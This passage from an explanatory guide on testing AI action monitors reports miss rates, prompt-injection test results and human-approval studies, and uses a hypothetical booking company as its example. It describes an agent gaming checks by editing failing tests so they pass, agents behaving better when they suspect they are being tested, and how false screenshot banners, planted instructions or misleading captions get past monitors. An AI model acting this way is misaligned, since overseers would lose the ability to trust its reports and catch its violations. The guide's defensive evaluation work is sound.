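An agent can also stage evidence in software. Before the test run, it could edit the two failing tests so that they always pass. The recorder would then capture 42 green rows, the log would be intact, the signature would be valid, and a query would find no failures. To rule this out, the company should run the tests from a copy that the agent can't edit and have the monitor review any change to the tests as a separate action.

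## Testing the finished monitor and acting on its verdicts

The booking company's monitor now includes a recorder that takes the screenshots, a form for the agent's claims, a first reading without those claims, and later checks of each claim. Testing each part alone can miss faults in how the parts fit together. For example, a monitor that passed every test on full-size images will overlook the red rows if the recorder's images reach it at half size. The company should submit its test cases the same way real work arrives and record whether the update would have gone live.

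### Held-out cases and testers who adapt

The company needs to run the final test on cases that nobody used while building the monitor. It should split its cases into two halves at the start and leave one half unopened until the design is finished. All variants of one incident, such as a failed update, should go in the same half. If the test results lead to further changes, the next final test needs new cases.

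Results for different kinds of text should stay separate. Suppose the final test gives these invented results:

| Text that came with the violations | Violations | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8 |
| False claims in the form | 100 | 10 |
| Honest but mistaken explanations | 100 | 14 |
| False banners in the screenshot | 100 | 31 |
| Planted instructions in the log | 100 | 7 |

The average miss rate is 14%, which the company might accept. But someone who wanted to get past this monitor would use a banner, and then the miss rate would be 31%.

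The company also needs testers who know the design and can adapt their attacks. They should have the monitor's instructions and the form, and see the same refusals an agent would. The company should set the number of attempts in advance and report how many violations got through on the first attempt and within, say, twenty. The effort put into the attacks can greatly change the measured miss rate. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured miss rates from 0.5% to 20.8% for the same monitor, depending on how far they had optimised the test attacks.

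Models also often suspect that they are being tested, so an agent may behave better in the company's test than in ordinary work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes one evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs.

Besides misses and false alarms, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Claude models that review code changes, measures how often a repeated review changes the verdict and how much of the accepted work is correct. The last figure depends on how common violations are. If *w* is the share of actions that are violations, *m* the miss rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of approved actions that are violations is

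$$\frac{w\,m}{w\,m + (1-w)(1-F)}$$

The hypothetical monitor from the measurement section misses 20% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If one action in a hundred is a violation, 0.2% of the actions it approves will be violations. In one collection of code changes that had passed their tests, the study counts 16.7% as wrong. If violations were that common, 4.3% of the approved actions would be violations, even though the monitor's error rates are the same.

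The company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the monitor's model, and whenever the agent's model changes, because a new agent will write different explanations. It should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their verdicts one by one, as in the paired test. The easy violations make a good first check, since a new monitor that misses large red rows doesn't need further testing. If the provider lets customers stay on a fixed model version, the company can finish the test before it switches.

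### The published error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode in March 2026 on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. The table shows the results for auto mode's quick first stage alone and for both stages together.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
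|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in a hundred were a violation, the second stage would prevent about 800 false alarms per 10,000 actions and add about ten misses. This is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 77 times as harmful as a false alarm. The second stage seems to distinguish violations from other actions better as well as raise the threshold, because d′, calculated from the first two columns, rises from 2.9 to 3.6 while *c* rises from −0.07 to 0.85.

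The miss rate is very uncertain. The monitor missed nine of 52 actions, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 30%. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they can't include overreach that nobody noticed.

Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions. It also caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories: running outside code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Including other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, lowered the prompt injection figure to 90.2%. They explain that Auto-review let the additional missed cases through mostly because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with its ratings.

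The reported miss rates for overreaching actions, about 10% for Auto-review and 17% for auto mode, are not directly comparable. Auto-review's rate comes from artificial cases and auto mode's from real ones. The choice of cases can matter a lot. In Anthropic's own results, auto mode missed three times as large a share of the real overreach as of the artificial data leaks. The two companies also wrote their own definitions of a dangerous action, and Auto-review reviews only actions that need to leave the sandbox.

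False alarm rates are just as hard to compare. Trębacz and colleagues used users' approvals as the standard when they found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, but a user's approval doesn't prove that an action was harmless. The rate also depends on the denominator. In their example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and Auto-review reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Those seven are about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions.

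None of these figures estimates how often a monitor would miss two red rows in a screenshot. Comparing the two systems would require running both on the same actions with the same labels, and the booking company would have to use its own screenshots.

### The Trajectory Labs injection test

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios with planted text meant to make an agent do something harmful, such as leaking data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times per configuration, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026.

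| Agent | Without a monitor | With its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average | 0% (auto mode) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% (Auto-review) |

The auto mode result mainly shows that the Claude agents resisted these attacks by themselves, which left the monitor almost nothing to stop. If the three Claude models faced 720 attacks each, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which reduced the number of successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42, or by about 70%. However, Auto-review still let through more attacks than the unguarded Claude agents did.

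Even zero successes leave some room for doubt. If an attack never succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 720 attempts, the limit is 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are closely related. If every repeat gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts and the limit would be 4%.

Attacks on the OpenAI models succeeded more often when the agent operated a browser through screenshots than when tools returned text, while auto mode stopped all attacks in both kinds of task. Trajectory Labs used the same browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The difference between browser and text tasks is a good reason to test planted instructions in screenshots separately. However, the test counted harmful actions by the agent,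 so it can't show whether a monitor would have judged a picture correctly.

The 5.83% may be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published these results in August. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and didn't adapt them to the tested systems. Willison (2026) reports that later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger claims works 80% of the time.

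### People as the fallback

Many systems rely on a person to catch what the monitor misses. To test how well ordinary approval works, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

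| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The setting limits what we can conclude from this. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so a mistake could not damage their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they didn't know the study was about dangerous commands. The reported results also don't include the testers' false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

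Figures from real use suggest that the habit also occurs outside the study. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, yet they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but people do push back when the question is larger and comes up less often.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, and people who work on riskier systems may prefer to approve actions by hand.

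The study is therefore strong evidence against using a stream of routine prompts as a safeguard. We can infer much less from it about a trained reviewer who receives three flagged cases a day with the evidence attached. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

For the booking company, the most worrying number in the table is the 800. If the testers had been able to override auto mode as casually as they approved ordinary prompts, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have stayed blocked. A visible warning would probably make people more careful, but users shouldn't be able to click away a flag like an ordinary prompt. The reviewer should see the recorder's images and the monitor's reason before reading anything the agent wrote.

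### What happens after a flag

The company has several possible responses to a flag, and it can combine them.

| Response | When it makes sense | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action and give a reason | The work can wait | The update stays on the test server until both tests pass |
| Ask for better evidence | The monitor can't read or find something it needs | The recorder captures the unclear rows again at full size |
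| Run a slower second check | The first check is quick and raises many false alarms | A stronger model reads the recorder's images without the agent's claims |
| Stop and call a person | The agent keeps getting refusals, or the action is irreversible | A reviewer takes over after three refusals, and always decides on deleting the old database |

Blocking an action often causes little disruption. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of Auto-review's refusals. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry only once after a false alarm. If the monitor requests better evidence, the recorder should supply it, not the agent.

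Limits on repeated refusals, such as auto mode's three in a row or twenty in total, have to be set according to the monitor's false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.4%, an honest agent would reach twenty refusals after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. At the invented booking monitor's 10% rate, it would reach twenty after about 200, so the company would have to raise the limit or, preferably, reduce the false alarms. The chance of three false alarms in a row is also higher than 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%), because a monitor that misreads a page once will often misread it again.

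Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when nobody is available to review a flag. Auto mode ends the process if it runs without a user interface. The booking company could leave the update blocked until morning. Without such a rule, a fast flag may achieve little. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an incident in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. If the flag had automatically paused the agent, the reviewer would have had time to think without the agent continuing to work.

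### Two checks and one caption

A second check can reduce misses or false alarms, depending on how the company combines the verdicts. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of harmless actions, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20% | 10% |
| Flag if either check flags | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |
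| Flag only if both checks flag | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so its second stage removed most of the false alarms but increased the misses. The first stage has to err toward flagging, because the second stage checks only the actions that the first one flags.

The same weakness exists in reviews of past work. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million on to Claude for review. An earlier, narrower search had left out a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, so reviewers could not have found it by reading the selected transcripts more carefully.

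The 4% in the table depends on independence, which a shared caption can destroy. Imagine 100 violations with false captions. For 30 of them the caption is convincing, and each check misses 90% of these. For the other 70 it is clumsy, and each check misses 10%. Each check then misses 27 + 7 = 34 violations. Multiplying 34% by 34% suggests that about 12 violations would get past both. But the misses are concentrated in the same 30 cases, so the expected number is

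$$30 \times 0.9^2 + 70 \times 0.1^2 = 24.3 + 0.7 = 25$$

The second check has caught only nine of the 34 violations that the first one missed. In general, for miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, the chance that both checks miss a violation is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 for independent errors and about 0.6 in this example.

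Now suppose the second check doesn't receive the caption and misses 20% of the violations, regardless of their captions. About seven violations then get past both checks. This check would be more useful than an otherwise much better one that the caption can mislead.

The two stages of auto mode read the same input, apart from the final instruction, so a misleading user message can affect both. Anthropic adds a more independent check with a separate scanner that looks for planted instructions in tool output. The approving monitor never sees that output. For an attack to succeed, a planted sentence that gets past the scanner must still lead the agent to an action that the monitor will approve without seeing the sentence.

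In the study of human testers, the testers and auto mode made nearly independent errors. Both missed the same 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with an expected 9.5% if their errors had been fully independent. The testers still added very little, because they caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. A useful second check therefore has to be good at the task as well as different from the first.

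The booking company can measure this by running both checks on the same held-out violations, with the misleading text present wherever it would be in real use. If the share of violations that both checks miss is well above the product of their individual miss rates, the company should look at what the checks have in common, starting with the text they both read.
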